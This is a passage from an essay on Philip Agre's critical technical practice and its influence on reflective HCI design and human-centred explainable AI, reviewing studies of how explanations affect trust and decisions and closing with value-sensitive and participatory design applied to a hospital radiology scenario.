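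Agre's notebooks are poor evidence about people in general, especially since he already had doubts about planning. AI researchers would not have minded, because they used introspection for inspiration. They judged ideas by the finished program, so Agre had to build one.

He wrote the first program, RA, for the blocks world, a simulated table of labelled blocks that AI researchers often used for tests. A conventional program would work out all the moves for building a tower before making any. RA instead kept reasoning afresh about its situation, as quickly as it could, and never committed to a complete plan. If a block fell off halfway through, a conventional program's remaining moves might no longer make sense, but RA would carry on from wherever the blocks now were.

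Chapman wrote the second program, Pengi, with some help from Agre towards the end. It played a video game called Pengo, in which bees chase a penguin around a maze of ice blocks, and both sides can kick the blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Agre and Chapman (1987) reported in *Pengi* that the program produced complex activity that looked planned, without needing an explicit model of the world. A conventional program might store every bee under its own name, with its coordinates. Pengi identified things by what they meant for the penguin at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", so the same rule applied to any bee that was chasing it. Spector quotes the pair's view that "life is a continual improvisation, a matter of deciding what to do now".

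A few years later, Agre admitted that both programs still contained an assumption he had hoped to escape. Each had a view of its world from directly overhead, as if from infinitely far away, and acted on it only through a cartoon hand or a cartoon penguin. In RA's world the blocks were labelled with their names, so the program never had to work out which symbol belonged to which object. Pengi had more realistic vision and did not take in the whole screen automatically. But it had no body and therefore no real location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. The game was also too random for stable routines to help. Pengi could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen, much as RA relied on names. A person standing at a sink has an easier time because most of the kitchen is behind them and the sponge is in its usual place.

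Agre did not consider the programs failures, and he thought some of their techniques might last. The programs also support his belief in building things, since he noticed the overhead view only when he looked back at what he and Chapman had made. Thirty years later, Ehsan and Riedl's own *Frogger* program took its input from a grid of squares seen from above.

### The demand for a better program

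When Agre explained his ideas to other AI researchers, they told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. At the time he couldn't say what was wrong with this challenge, but in the chapter he gives three reasons for rejecting it.

The simplest reason is that every field needs room to examine its own methods. If each paper has to end with a new working system, a lot of useful criticism will never appear. Agre's next reason is that AI researchers made claims about knowledge and learning, as scientists do, but answered criticism as engineers do, by asking whose system performed better. A scientist can show that a theory of learning is false without offering another, and a program that wins at chess may still be a bad account of how people play it. His last reason concerns the elastic vocabulary. Anyone who built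 a different kind of program would hear that it too had knowledge and executed plans, so it was nothing new. In effect, critics were being told to express their disagreement in the vocabulary they were objecting to.

The argument about science and engineering seems the best of the three, but it applies only to criticism of claims about people. If a company claims only that its planner schedules deliveries well, it is reasonable to ask a critic for a better scheduler. The argument about vocabulary applies to "improvisation" as well as "planning". If "planning" also covers a program written to avoid planning, the statement that people act by planning rules nothing out, and Agre is right to call it vague. "Improvisation" can become vague just as easily, since a planner that makes a new plan every second could count as an improviser.

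Agre goes on to list four difficulties that face anyone who tries to build an alternative, and he had met all of them himself:

1. People cannot easily become aware of everything they assume. It took him years to notice the overhead view.
2. An intuition is hard to turn into a technical method. He spent many months going back and forth between his notebooks and ideas he could program.
3. Colleagues can describe a new method in old terms. After Pengi came out, AI researchers started to talk about "reactive planning".
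4. A real application needs several methods at once, and the borrowed ones may pull the new one back towards the old assumptions.

As a student, Agre had believed in revolution and wanted to start again from scratch. He gave this up because people trained in AI cannot shed their habits at will, any more than an American can decide to become Thai. He came to think that critics should stay in conversation with researchers whose basic assumptions they find badly wrong, and should judge a project by how rigorously it deals with the difficulties built into its own design. Quoting Heidegger at engineers only does damage, and Agre admits that he had caused bad feeling this way. He had in mind a cycle in which researchers hit an impasse, trace it to a confusion in their ideas, rebuild, and reach another impasse, from which they learn more.

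### What would count against a criticism?

Even if Agre is right that a critic need not produce a better program, there should be some way to show that the critic is wrong, and the chapter begins to offer one. If a project rests on a mistake about human beings, the mistake ought to cause trouble in practice, so Agre tells the critic to work out what that trouble would be and look for it. If the critic finds it, researchers can reinterpret their work in light of it. If the critic finds none, Agre suggests asking why researchers have overlooked it, because vague wording, notation or the design of an experiment can hide a failure.

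Agre leaves out the possibility that nobody has found any trouble because the criticism is mistaken. A critic who never considers this can't be shown to be wrong, because they can treat any failure as confirmation and any success as hiding a failure not yet found. Critics can avoid this by saying beforehand where the trouble should appear and how long people should search for it before giving up. For example, a critic of planning might predict that planners will get steadily worse as their surroundings become less predictable, even with faster computers and more detailed models. If planners coped well, that would be evidence against the criticism.

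The fourth step, building something, provides another check. If a program built around the neglected aspect runs into the same trouble as its predecessors, either the critic has blamed the wrong assumption or the program has not escaped it. Pengi left both explanations open. But because it existed, people could attack it on technical grounds, and researchers can make progress in a dispute like that without first agreeing about Heidegger. Matthew Ginsberg wrote an article against "universal plans", plans that specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, and extended his criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in the same issue of the magazine with *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

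Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write that Agre's challenge opened a space in AI and led to advances in "situated action", the study of behaviour as a response to circumstances. Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers (2015) report in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* that the Pengi paper was named the most important paper of its conference nine years after it was published. Agre is less sure what this proves, because the paper appeared just as US military strategy was shifting towards autonomous battlefield robots. He says he cannot know how much that shift influenced the reception of his work, or even its direction. Khovanskaya and colleagues add that AI researchers adopted the technique and ignored the criticism. Agre's case is therefore a weaker precedent than Ehsan and Riedl suggest. It shows that criticism can lead to a useful program, but most of the field kept its old ideas.

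In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, the philosopher Jethro Masís (2014) argues that Agre's programs could never have done what Agre wanted. Masís admires Agre for exposing the metaphors inside technical work. But Agre also hoped to program Heidegger's account of how people handle familiar things, as when a carpenter attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. Masís replies that human existence is open-ended in a way that no program can capture, and that Agre was still treating people as machines. This objection is even harder to test than Agre's, because Masís could reject any program, however good, on the grounds that it is a program.

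### Reflective design

Agre's idea had more influence in human-computer interaction (HCI), where researchers already worked with designers and social scientists. Sengers co-organised a workshop called "Reflective HCI: Towards a Critical Technical Practice" at the 2004 CHI conference in Vienna. *Reflective HCI Workshop* (Mateas, 2003) announced it as a chance to question a field's philosophical and cultural foundations and so find new technical possibilities. According to *Usable Reflexivity* (Blythe and Light, 2004), a paper for the workshop, some researchers were unhappy that HCI projects were judged partly by whether companies could release the results, and that a "better" product meant one that performed better.

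The following year, Sengers and colleagues turned Agre's idea into a design method. They took the idea of critical reflection from critical theory, a tradition that includes Marxism and feminism. Enlightenment philosophers had urged people to reason for themselves instead of accepting what authorities said. Later thinkers objected that people reason from unexamined assumptions, many of which come from the politics of race, gender and money, and that reasoning harder will not necessarily reveal them. Critical reflection therefore involves questioning those assumptions as well as thinking carefully. A bank clerk who checks an applicant's figures twice is thinking carefully, but one who wonders why the bank judges people by their current balance has begun to reflect critically. For Sengers and colleagues, reflection should also change how people experience things, just as learning about factory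 farming can change how someone feels when shopping for meat.

Besides including users and dropping the need for an impasse, Sengers and colleagues changed the purpose of criticism. Agre wanted it to solve technical problems, whereas they were willing to start a project because they had doubts about its values. In *Critical technical practice as a methodology for values in design*, Boehner, David and colleagues (2005) used four case studies to argue that the method can uncover values hidden in a design.

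One project in *Reflective Design* concerned handheld guides for art museums. The guides worked well enough, so Agre would have had no impasse to start from. But their designers had assumed that a visit consists of experts passing information to novices, and had neglected its social and emotional side. The researchers first let visitors add comments to the guide. Few did, and a common explanation was "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." Visitors had accepted the designers' assumption. The researchers then asked each visitor to design a small mark, which the guide left beside every object the visitor looked up, so that other people could ask who else had been there. One visitor found an object with a single earlier mark and wondered whether it belonged to "a kindred spirit".

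In the other project, the researchers challenged the assumption that a communication device should carry as much information as possible and connect as many people as possible. They made a device for couples who lived far apart that sent only a single bit. Each partner had a small circle on their computer screen. When one partner clicked it, the other's circle turned bright red, then faded over twelve hours. Five couples tried it and kept a daily logbook, in which they could invent their own rating scales. One person added a scale for whether the device was "driving us apart" and gave it 4 out of 7. Another accused the researchers of spreading computer dependency.

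Sengers and colleagues took this scepticism as a sign that they had encouraged reflection. They would presumably have welcomed enthusiasm too, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. They acknowledge that a system users may interpret as they like has no benchmark fixed in advance, and that methods for recognising a failed design were still being developed. They also could not tell how much of the reflection came from the device and how much from the logbook, which they could have tested by giving other couples the logbook alone.

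The problem remained ten years later. Khovanskaya and colleagues describe a tool that displayed patterns of language in political news, which regular readers used for at least eight weeks during the 2012 US election campaign. The designers hoped that readers would reflect on how every source frames the news, but many used it to detect bias because they believed that some reporting is simply factual. If the researchers had explained the tool's purpose, any reflection might have come from the explanation. Because they did not explain it, most readers missed that purpose. The researchers also did not accept that facts can come without a frame, so a reader who thought hard about this and disagreed with them could easily have been counted as failing to reflect.

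Two of the three researchers also put up posters at a farmers' market with deliberately provocative proposals, such as ropes and poles that would rearrange themselves to direct the crowds. They left their university's name off the posters. Some visitors complained, thinking the plans were real and came from the market's management. The management then turned down any further collaboration. Khovanskaya and colleagues note that the hostility could be read as a legitimate result, since it showed that people valued the market as a gathering place. To their credit, they also treat the broken relationship as a drawback of their method.

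### What XAI inherited

Agre left academia in 2009, as Masís recounts, and others have applied his idea well beyond planning. *Article on "Pluralising critical technical practice" in Convergence* (Gray, 2023) summarises an article by Gray, Daniela van Geenen and Karin van Es on critical technical practice in media art, teaching and the digital humanities. They keep Agre's definition, in which "critical reflection upon the practice is part of the practice itself", and welcome the variety of uses. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) uses critical technical practice as its main method and lists other recent uses, including anti-racist HCI, the recovery of forgotten ideas from the history of machine learning, and reflective work on explainable machine learning.

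Some of Agre's successors think he expected too much of engineers. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which presents itself as strongly influenced by him, treats technical work as necessary but not sufficient, and calls for feedback from the places where people use a system. A bank's engineers, for example, could examine their own assumptions for months without learning what a refused applicant could have told them. *Abstracted Away* (2026) looks at the researchers themselves. It places Agre first among those who tried to give AI research a habit of self-examination, and finds that the field has long lacked one. The paper's researchers use their own experience as material, as Agre did in his notes on washing up, but go well beyond him by also treating their emotions as possible signs of real harm.

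The version of Agre's method that Ehsan and Riedl adopted is largely that of Sengers, whom they thank in their 2020 paper. They treat the model-centred view as XAI's core metaphor and the person who needs the explanation as the neglected aspect. They also adopted the principle from *Reflective Design* that technology should leave people room to doubt how it works. Their suggestion that an explanation might encourage scepticism instead of acceptance comes close to applying this principle directly.

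Sengers and colleagues dropped the requirement of an impasse, so an XAI researcher can question any assumption at any time. This makes the method more useful, because a field can be on the wrong track even when its systems work well, as the museum guides did. But it also removes the only part of Agre's version that a sceptic could check, namely whether the predicted trouble existed. XAI researchers can still check for it, and could start with the gap between perceived and actual understanding in the toxicity experiment. Agre would have asked which assumption about explanation had led researchers to expect the two to go together.

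## The criticism of explainability as a property of the model

One assumption the field may hold is that people only need to see inside the model. In The Gradient, Ehsan sums it up as "If you can just open the black box, everything else will be fine." He calls this a myth, and hardly anyone would defend it in those words, but it has a sensible argument behind it. The reasoning is that an explanation shows people how a model reached its output, which helps them understand the model. They can then tell when to trust it, so they will take its good advice and reject its bad advice.

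*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the idea's success to 2016, when the European Union adopted the GDPR and DARPA set up its programme, with users' trust as the main goal. DARPA funded post-hoc methods, and models simple enough to understand directly received relatively little attention. Post-hoc methods are also convenient because a company can add one to a finished system without changing the model, how its staff work, or who is responsible for mistakes.

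The model-centred view makes most sense for engineers who are debugging a model. Suppose a chart shows that a loan model's estimate of default risk drops sharply for applicants aged exactly 38 and rises again at 39. Nothing special happens to people at 38, so an engineer would suspect a fault in the data and know where to look. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence that people debug a model better when their understanding of it matches how it behaves. Afroogh and colleagues agree that developers have benefited most from XAI, although DARPA had meant it for end users. An engineer needs facts about the model to fix it, whereas a clerk or a doctor wants to make a decision about somebody else.

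### Where the "ability" in explainability lies

In 2020 Ehsan and Riedl asked whether the "ability" in "explainability" belongs to the model, to the person interpreting it, or to both. If it belonged to the model alone, a small decision tree would be explainable even to someone who had no idea how to read one. If it belonged to the person alone, a clever enough reader could make sense of any neural network from a printout of its numbers, which nobody can. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that the meaning of an explanation may arise between the two, at the moment when someone has to act. Liao and Varshney put more weight on the person, and write that explainability is "not intrinsic to the model". (Liao has worked with Ehsan, so this is not a fully independent opinion.)

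A defender of the model-centred view could accept all this and reply that simpler models are still easier to explain to nearly everyone. The criticism therefore needs a longer argument:

1. People want an explanation so that they can do something, such as decide whether to follow a piece of advice.
2. To do it, they must understand the explanation, be able to judge whether the model's reasoning is sound, and be in a position to act on that judgement.
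3. A true account of the model guarantees none of these.
4. So a true account can leave someone unable to act, and a more accurate one will not help if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

The third premise carries most of the weight. Afroogh and colleagues give one reason to believe it, which is that explanations often highlight "suppressor variables". These are inputs that have no statistical connection with what the model predicts but help it cancel out noise. Imagine a model that estimates people's body weight after they have stepped on a scale in their coats:

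estimated body weight = scale reading − coat weight

A faithful explanation would show that coat weight had a large negative effect on the model's prediction. Coats may have nothing to do with body weight, and the model may only be correcting the scale reading for the coat, but a reader could easily conclude that people in heavy coats tend to be thin. The explanation is true, but a reader needs to know something about statistics and scales to avoid being misled by it.

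Sometimes people understand an explanation but still hesitate to act on it. Ehsan and Riedl describe an engineer who rents computing capacity for a company, using an AI system that recommends how much to rent. If she rents too little, the company's services may crash, and if she rents too much, she wastes its money. The system supports its recommendation with data on past use. Even if she understands the data, she may hesitate because several teams depend on her choice and she has to answer to them.

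### A firewall system that nobody used

Ehsan saw a case of this at an unnamed technology company. A firewall controls which connections can enter a network. Staff sometimes open a port, a numbered entry point, and forget to close it, and over time the forgotten ports become a security risk. The company had spent heavily on an AI system to help its security analysts deal with these ports. The system was accurate and gave technical explanations for its decisions, but the analysts hardly used it. The team's director thought it needed better models or better-worded explanations, and had brought in Ehsan because of his work on rationales.

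Ehsan instead followed the four steps that he and Riedl had taken from Agre. He began with the team's assumption that any problem with an AI system must be a problem with the AI. To find out what this left out, he interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and found that the company's culture influenced the analysts more than the quality of the explanations did. He then centred the project on that culture, through design sessions and exercises about what the analysts valued. They told him that the arrangement was unfair because they might lose their jobs over the system's mistakes, but had no legitimate way to contest its advice. For the last step, he built a record of what colleagues had done with similar recommendations.

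The analysts' refusal was rational. Suppose the system is right 98% of the time and an analyst receives 500 recommendations a year to close a port (the figures are invented). If she follows them all, she closes 490 forgotten ports without anyone noticing, but she also closes 10 that some department still needs, and everybody notices those. The explanation "No traffic for 90 days" might be true in all 500 cases, but it doesn't identify which port belongs to a program that runs once a year, or protect her when she closes that port.

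Ehsan's account of the problem is more convincing than his evidence for the solution. He reports that after the company added the record, "engagement shot through the roof", but he gives no figures, and he designed the solution. The analysts might have engaged more with any new version once somebody had taken their complaints seriously. More use also does not guarantee better decisions, since an analyst who sees that her colleagues accepted similar advice may feel safer accepting bad advice.

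A sceptic could also say that the case is about blame and has little to do with explanation. Perhaps the managers could have solved the problem by promising not to punish anyone who followed the system in good faith. Ehsan concludes that explainability has to include more than the model, but one could equally conclude that the analysts never lacked an explanation. Either way, the director was wrong to expect a better account of the model to get people to use it.

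### Researchers who build explanations for themselves

In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had already suggested that technical teams make this mistake because they rely on their own sense of what a good explanation is. The subtitle comes from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design it for themselves. Miller and colleagues thought AI researchers were doing the same with explanations.

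Miller and colleagues checked this by going through the reading list for a 2017 workshop on XAI, which the field's own researchers had put together. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no relevant social science research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Fourteen of the papers had a method to evaluate, and only four of those evaluated it with data on human behaviour. They call the survey "merely illustrative", and the scoring was crude. The LIME paper, for example, got zero for its use of social science, even though its inventors had learned what people need by running their own experiments.

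The research that these papers ignored has practical consequences. For example, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. If someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window, "because he was hot" is a poor answer if they expected him to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that too. Similarly, a list of weights may not tell a refused loan applicant why they were refused instead of approved. People also usually expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and fill in the rest themselves.

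People prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human explanations. Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may help establish trust, if that is the main goal. But this comes close to the assumption Ehsan and Riedl object to, that an explanation succeeds when the user accepts it. Designers can learn from social science what people find convincing, and they could use it to make bad advice more convincing too.

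### How people use and misuse explanations

If anyone can understand a model by inspecting it, data scientists should be able to. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. To inspect the model, some participants were given SHAP and others a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to inspect directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input.

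Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong at 38. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike but dismissed it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

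Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. The scrambled charts lowered their confidence in the model, but few said they suspected anything, and the group was just as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. Even in debugging, which is the best case for the model-centred view, a chart therefore helps only if the engineer is looking for problems.

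Laypeople can do worse with an explanation than without one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw the formula behind them. The simplest version had two inputs:

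price = fixed amount + (value per bathroom × bathrooms) + (value per square foot × area)

Everyone saw the same predictions, and the formula was the model itself rather than an approximation. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. The two-input formula contained a clue to the error, since it adds the full value of every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

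The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layouts. In the last experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula then did almost no harm. People also corrected the model's mistakes better in another experiment, where they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

Explanations in words can mislead people, as formulas can. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so people were no more accurate on average, and they took longer to decide. Liao and Varshney also describe a test of a nutrition recommender in which people trusted explanations with no content about as much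 as real ones.

Afroogh and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When a biased AI system gave them advice with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. That fall reflects the combined effect of the biased advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made matters worse. But the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, which is what people most wanted explanations to do.

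### Reviews of the evidence up to 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed options. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

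People who got AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the same kind of advice without explanations, so almost all the benefit seems to come from the advice. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add just under one point.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies most at risk of bias, but only 0.05 in the most careful ones, where it could have been due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between feature-importance, counterfactual and example-based explanations. Results varied widely between studies, so explanations may help in some settings and do harm in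 others.

Other reviews mostly agree. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve accuracy or stop people from relying on it too much. They only included studies that dealt with overreliance, so their sample may make the problem look more common than it is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of individual predictions helped people no more than a statement of how confident the AI was. People can use a confidence score to judge when to be careful, even though it contains almost no information about how the model works.

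The results look better in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they got help from the AI, so the improvement may come from its prediction rather than its explanation. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included explanations. Haag's two comparisons show how misleading it can be to attribute such a gain entirely to the explanation.

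*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* offers better evidence for the model-centred view. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who were first given an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively. An explanation can apparently help people decide whether to delegate a task, even if it doesn't help them check a particular answer.

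### Explainability pitfalls

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) coined the term "explainability pitfall" for a harmful effect of an explanation that the designers neither wanted nor foresaw, such as misplaced trust or an exaggerated idea of what an AI can do. A "dark pattern", by contrast, is a design that tricks people on purpose, like a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription.

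Their example is the number robot from the space mission. They had shown its Q-values in good faith and did not expect the numbers to make the robot seem intelligent. Now that they have published the result, a dishonest company could turn the pitfall into a dark pattern by adding impressive numbers to a poor product.

Pitfalls are hard to find because they may appear only once people start to use an explanation, and they can look like success. Truss and colleagues found evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions of charts raised people's trust by making them feel that they understood. In the toxicity experiment, this feeling was unrelated to how much they actually understood. A company that relied on a customer survey would see trust and reported understanding rise, and would probably conclude that the design had worked.

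Ehsan and Riedl do not think good intentions excuse anyone, and they want designers to look for pitfalls in advance by testing explanations on many kinds of people and training staff and users to recognise the danger. They also recommend explanations that make people stop and think. For example, a designer could ask the AI students what the robot would have done if its Q-values had been different. They did not test these proposals, but Romeo and Conti's review gives the last one some support, since people who put more effort into checking an AI's advice were less complacent about its mistakes.

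The concept of a pitfall is very broad. It covers nearly every unwelcome surprise, and Ehsan and Riedl admit that they have no classification of pitfalls yet. A harm also counts as a pitfall only if nobody anticipated it, so, oddly, each published study that documents a pitfall should remove it from the category. For example, designers today can't plausibly say they didn't expect people to put too much trust in a screen full of unlabelled numbers.

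### Are poor methods and poor experiments to blame?

A defender of the model-centred view can reply that these failures come from bad tools and bad tests. Perhaps people made mistakes because approximations such as SHAP and LIME gave them an inaccurate picture of the model. Researchers have also often measured the wrong thing. Liao and Varshney warn that many researchers ask people to predict a model's output, which may not show whether an explanation helps with a real decision. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists 24 studies that measured whether people understood a model's behaviour, and only two that measured reliance. If so, XAI needs more accurate explanations and better experiments, but it can still treat explainability as a property of the model.

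The reply is partly right, because better tools do help people who inspect models for a living. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less effort. When the charts were nonsense, those with a GAM were also more likely to doubt the model.

An inaccurate description of the model can't explain the apartment result, because people saw the exact formula, and for some of them it had only two inputs. A sentence about the apartment helped them, even though it didn't describe the model any better. Someone defending explainability as a property of the model could call that sentence a better method of explanation, but then "better method" just means anything that helps a person do the task, which is what the human-centred researchers wanted.

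The complaint about poor experiments has less support. If bad experiments had been hiding the benefits of explanations, the careful ones should have found bigger benefits, but Haag found the opposite. However, Haag looked only at accuracy in classification tasks, and most of the studies used post-hoc methods. Simple models that people can inspect directly might still do better.

The evidence shows that showing people how a model works does not reliably improve their decisions, but it doesn't show that a more human-centred design would. Nor does it establish that XAI fails because researchers think too much about models. The persuasive explanations were designed with the reader in mind, and they still led people to accept wrong predictions. To find out whether a human-centred design works better, researchers would have to test both approaches in the same workplace. The firewall company, for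 instance, could have given half of its analysts a more accurate explanation and the other half the record of their colleagues' decisions, then counted how many forgotten ports each group closed and how many ports it closed by mistake.

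## Designing with the values of users and designers in view

The four steps Ehsan and Riedl took from Agre end with building something, but they don't cover whom to involve or what to do when those people disagree. For that, Ehsan and Riedl turned to two older traditions, value-sensitive design and participatory design, and applied them to an example from medicine.

Ehsan and Riedl describe a large American hospital where an AI system sorts the list of scans waiting for radiologists, the doctors who interpret them. If the order is bad, a report may miss its deadline, or an emergency trauma patient may wait while a radiologist reads a routine check-up. They based the scenario partly on their work with real radiologists, but they use it to raise questions and report no results. They ask what tensions exist between the hospital's administrators, the insurance industry and the radiologists, and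 which values each group wants the system to embody.

They leave the answers to the people involved, but some are easy to imagine. Suppose the system ranks a head scan first because of possible bleeding and a routine chest scan thirtieth. Administrators may want an explanation that keeps radiologists moving down the list so reports come out on time. Insurers may want a written justification they can compare with a bill. A radiologist who suspects that the chest scan is urgent may want grounds for reading it early, and some protection if that delays another report.

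### Investigating values

Batya Friedman and collaborators at the University of Washington have developed value-sensitive design since the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning use "value" to mean anything a person or group considers important in life. This includes morning tea, but they focus mostly on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. A design team carries out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, moving back and forth between them because each tends to change the others.

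In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system affects and what the values at stake mean. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. The radiology example has a similar gap, because patients have the most to lose from a bad order but are not among the three groups whose values Ehsan and Riedl ask about.

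In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) include "subjects", such as patients and customers, among four audiences for explanations. The other three are developers, operators, and validators such as auditors. For each audience, a designer asks what needs explaining and how to deliver the explanation. They illustrate their framework with an imagined case, so they haven't shown that it produces better explanations.

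The conceptual work also includes defining terms. Friedman and colleagues define trust as a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to harm from others but believes they would not inflict it. Computer scientists often use the word for a machine that performs as expected. The difference matters in the hospital if administrators have tuned the system to meet deadlines. A radiologist could then get an accurate account of what it detected in each scan and still not know whether to trust the people who set it up.

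Empirical investigations test the team's guesses about what people value, using anything from interviews to measurements of heart rate. In one project, researchers gave people in an office a large screen with a live view of the plaza outside, to see whether it had the benefits of a window. The office workers were direct stakeholders. But the researchers realised that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screen without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30 in depth. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, which the researchers would have missed if they had studied only the office workers.

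In technical investigations, the team examines how existing technology helps or hinders a value, or builds something that supports it. UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow over 20 years or more, had to address questions from residents who cared about walkable neighbourhoods. Because walking trips are short, the program needed a finer map than it would have for cars alone. Similarly, if radiologists want to correct the order of the list, the software has to accept and use their corrections, which better wording alone would not make possible.

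A project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers, went through this process more than once. Friedman's team first defined informed consent, then compared browsers from 1995 to 1999 with that definition. In 1999, browsers still accepted every cookie by default. The team modified the Mozilla browser to list cookies in a sidebar as they arrived. While testing it, they learned that people who face too many requests for consent start to answer automatically, so they added "minimal distraction" to their definition. A hospital that made radiologists read and approve a reason for every position on the list would probably run into the same problem.

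### A session with the Envisioning Cards

Teams that don't know where to begin can use *Envisioning Cards*, a deck by Friedman, Nathan and colleagues (2024). The second edition has 42 cards and is free to download. Its five suits are stakeholders, time, values, pervasiveness and "multi-lifespan", which covers problems that last longer than a human life. Each card has a title and a photograph on the front and a short design activity on the back.

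A guide for practitioners, also called *Envisioning Cards*, explains how to run a session. The team draws a card at random, does the activity, and draws another once it has made some progress. The team also displays the cards most relevant to the project where everyone can see them.

Ehsan and Riedl recommend the cards for finding tensions and political realities. Suppose the hospital's software team draws "Indirect Stakeholders". They might name the patients and the emergency doctors who can't treat them until the reports arrive. The next card is "Reappropriation", from the time suit, and the team considers what else people might eventually do with the system. Administrators could use the log of skipped cases to find out which radiologists depart from the list most often. "Political Realities" might then lead the team to ask who would resist deleting that log.

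All of this might take an afternoon, which is worth it to discover that a log could become a disciplinary tool. But the guide lists only the team as participants, so the team can discover only the problems it can imagine. Unless it includes a radiologist, the designers will be guessing about people who work nearby.

### Sharing the decisions

Participatory design is meant to give the people who will use a system, or be affected by it, a share in the decisions about it. The tradition goes back to Scandinavian projects of the 1970s, in which researchers worked with trade unions on the computers arriving in members' workplaces. Ehsan and Riedl describe its aim as democracy at every stage of design, and want it to challenge the balance of power between designers and users.

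A designer could follow value-sensitive design conscientiously, interview every radiologist in the hospital, and still make all the decisions alone. In participatory design, the radiologists help make those decisions. They might decide that they don't want an explanation beside each scan and would rather have a button for moving a case up the list. The designers would have to take this seriously even if they had spent a year on the explanations.

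*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes a project on mobile phones and safety for homeless young people, in which the young people designed alongside police officers and support service staff. Participants made paper and clay prototypes. Partway through, the researchers introduced prompts, including an Envisioning Card and a story about phones and safety by a homeless young person, and participants reconsidered their designs in response.

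### What it means to be sensitive to designers

In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues distinguish designers' personal values from the values a project has officially adopted and from those of its stakeholders. This suggests reading Ehsan and Riedl's demand for sensitivity to designers' values as a demand that designers know which values are their own, rather than as favouring people who already have most of the power. Designers should make these distinctions so that they don't build their own preferences into a system and assume that everyone agreed to them.

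In UrbanSim, for example, the designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed itself to treating all sides fairly, including residents who wanted room for businesses to expand. The designers could keep their opinions, but they scheduled regular reviews to check that the simulation still represented economic development fairly.

The designers of the radiology system probably believe that it works, and they may also want the hospital to keep using it because their jobs or publications depend on that. Both are reasons to write explanations that persuade. If the hospital's official aim is to catch emergencies, a review should ask whether the explanations help people do that or only encourage them to follow the list.

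### Acceptance or reasonable scepticism

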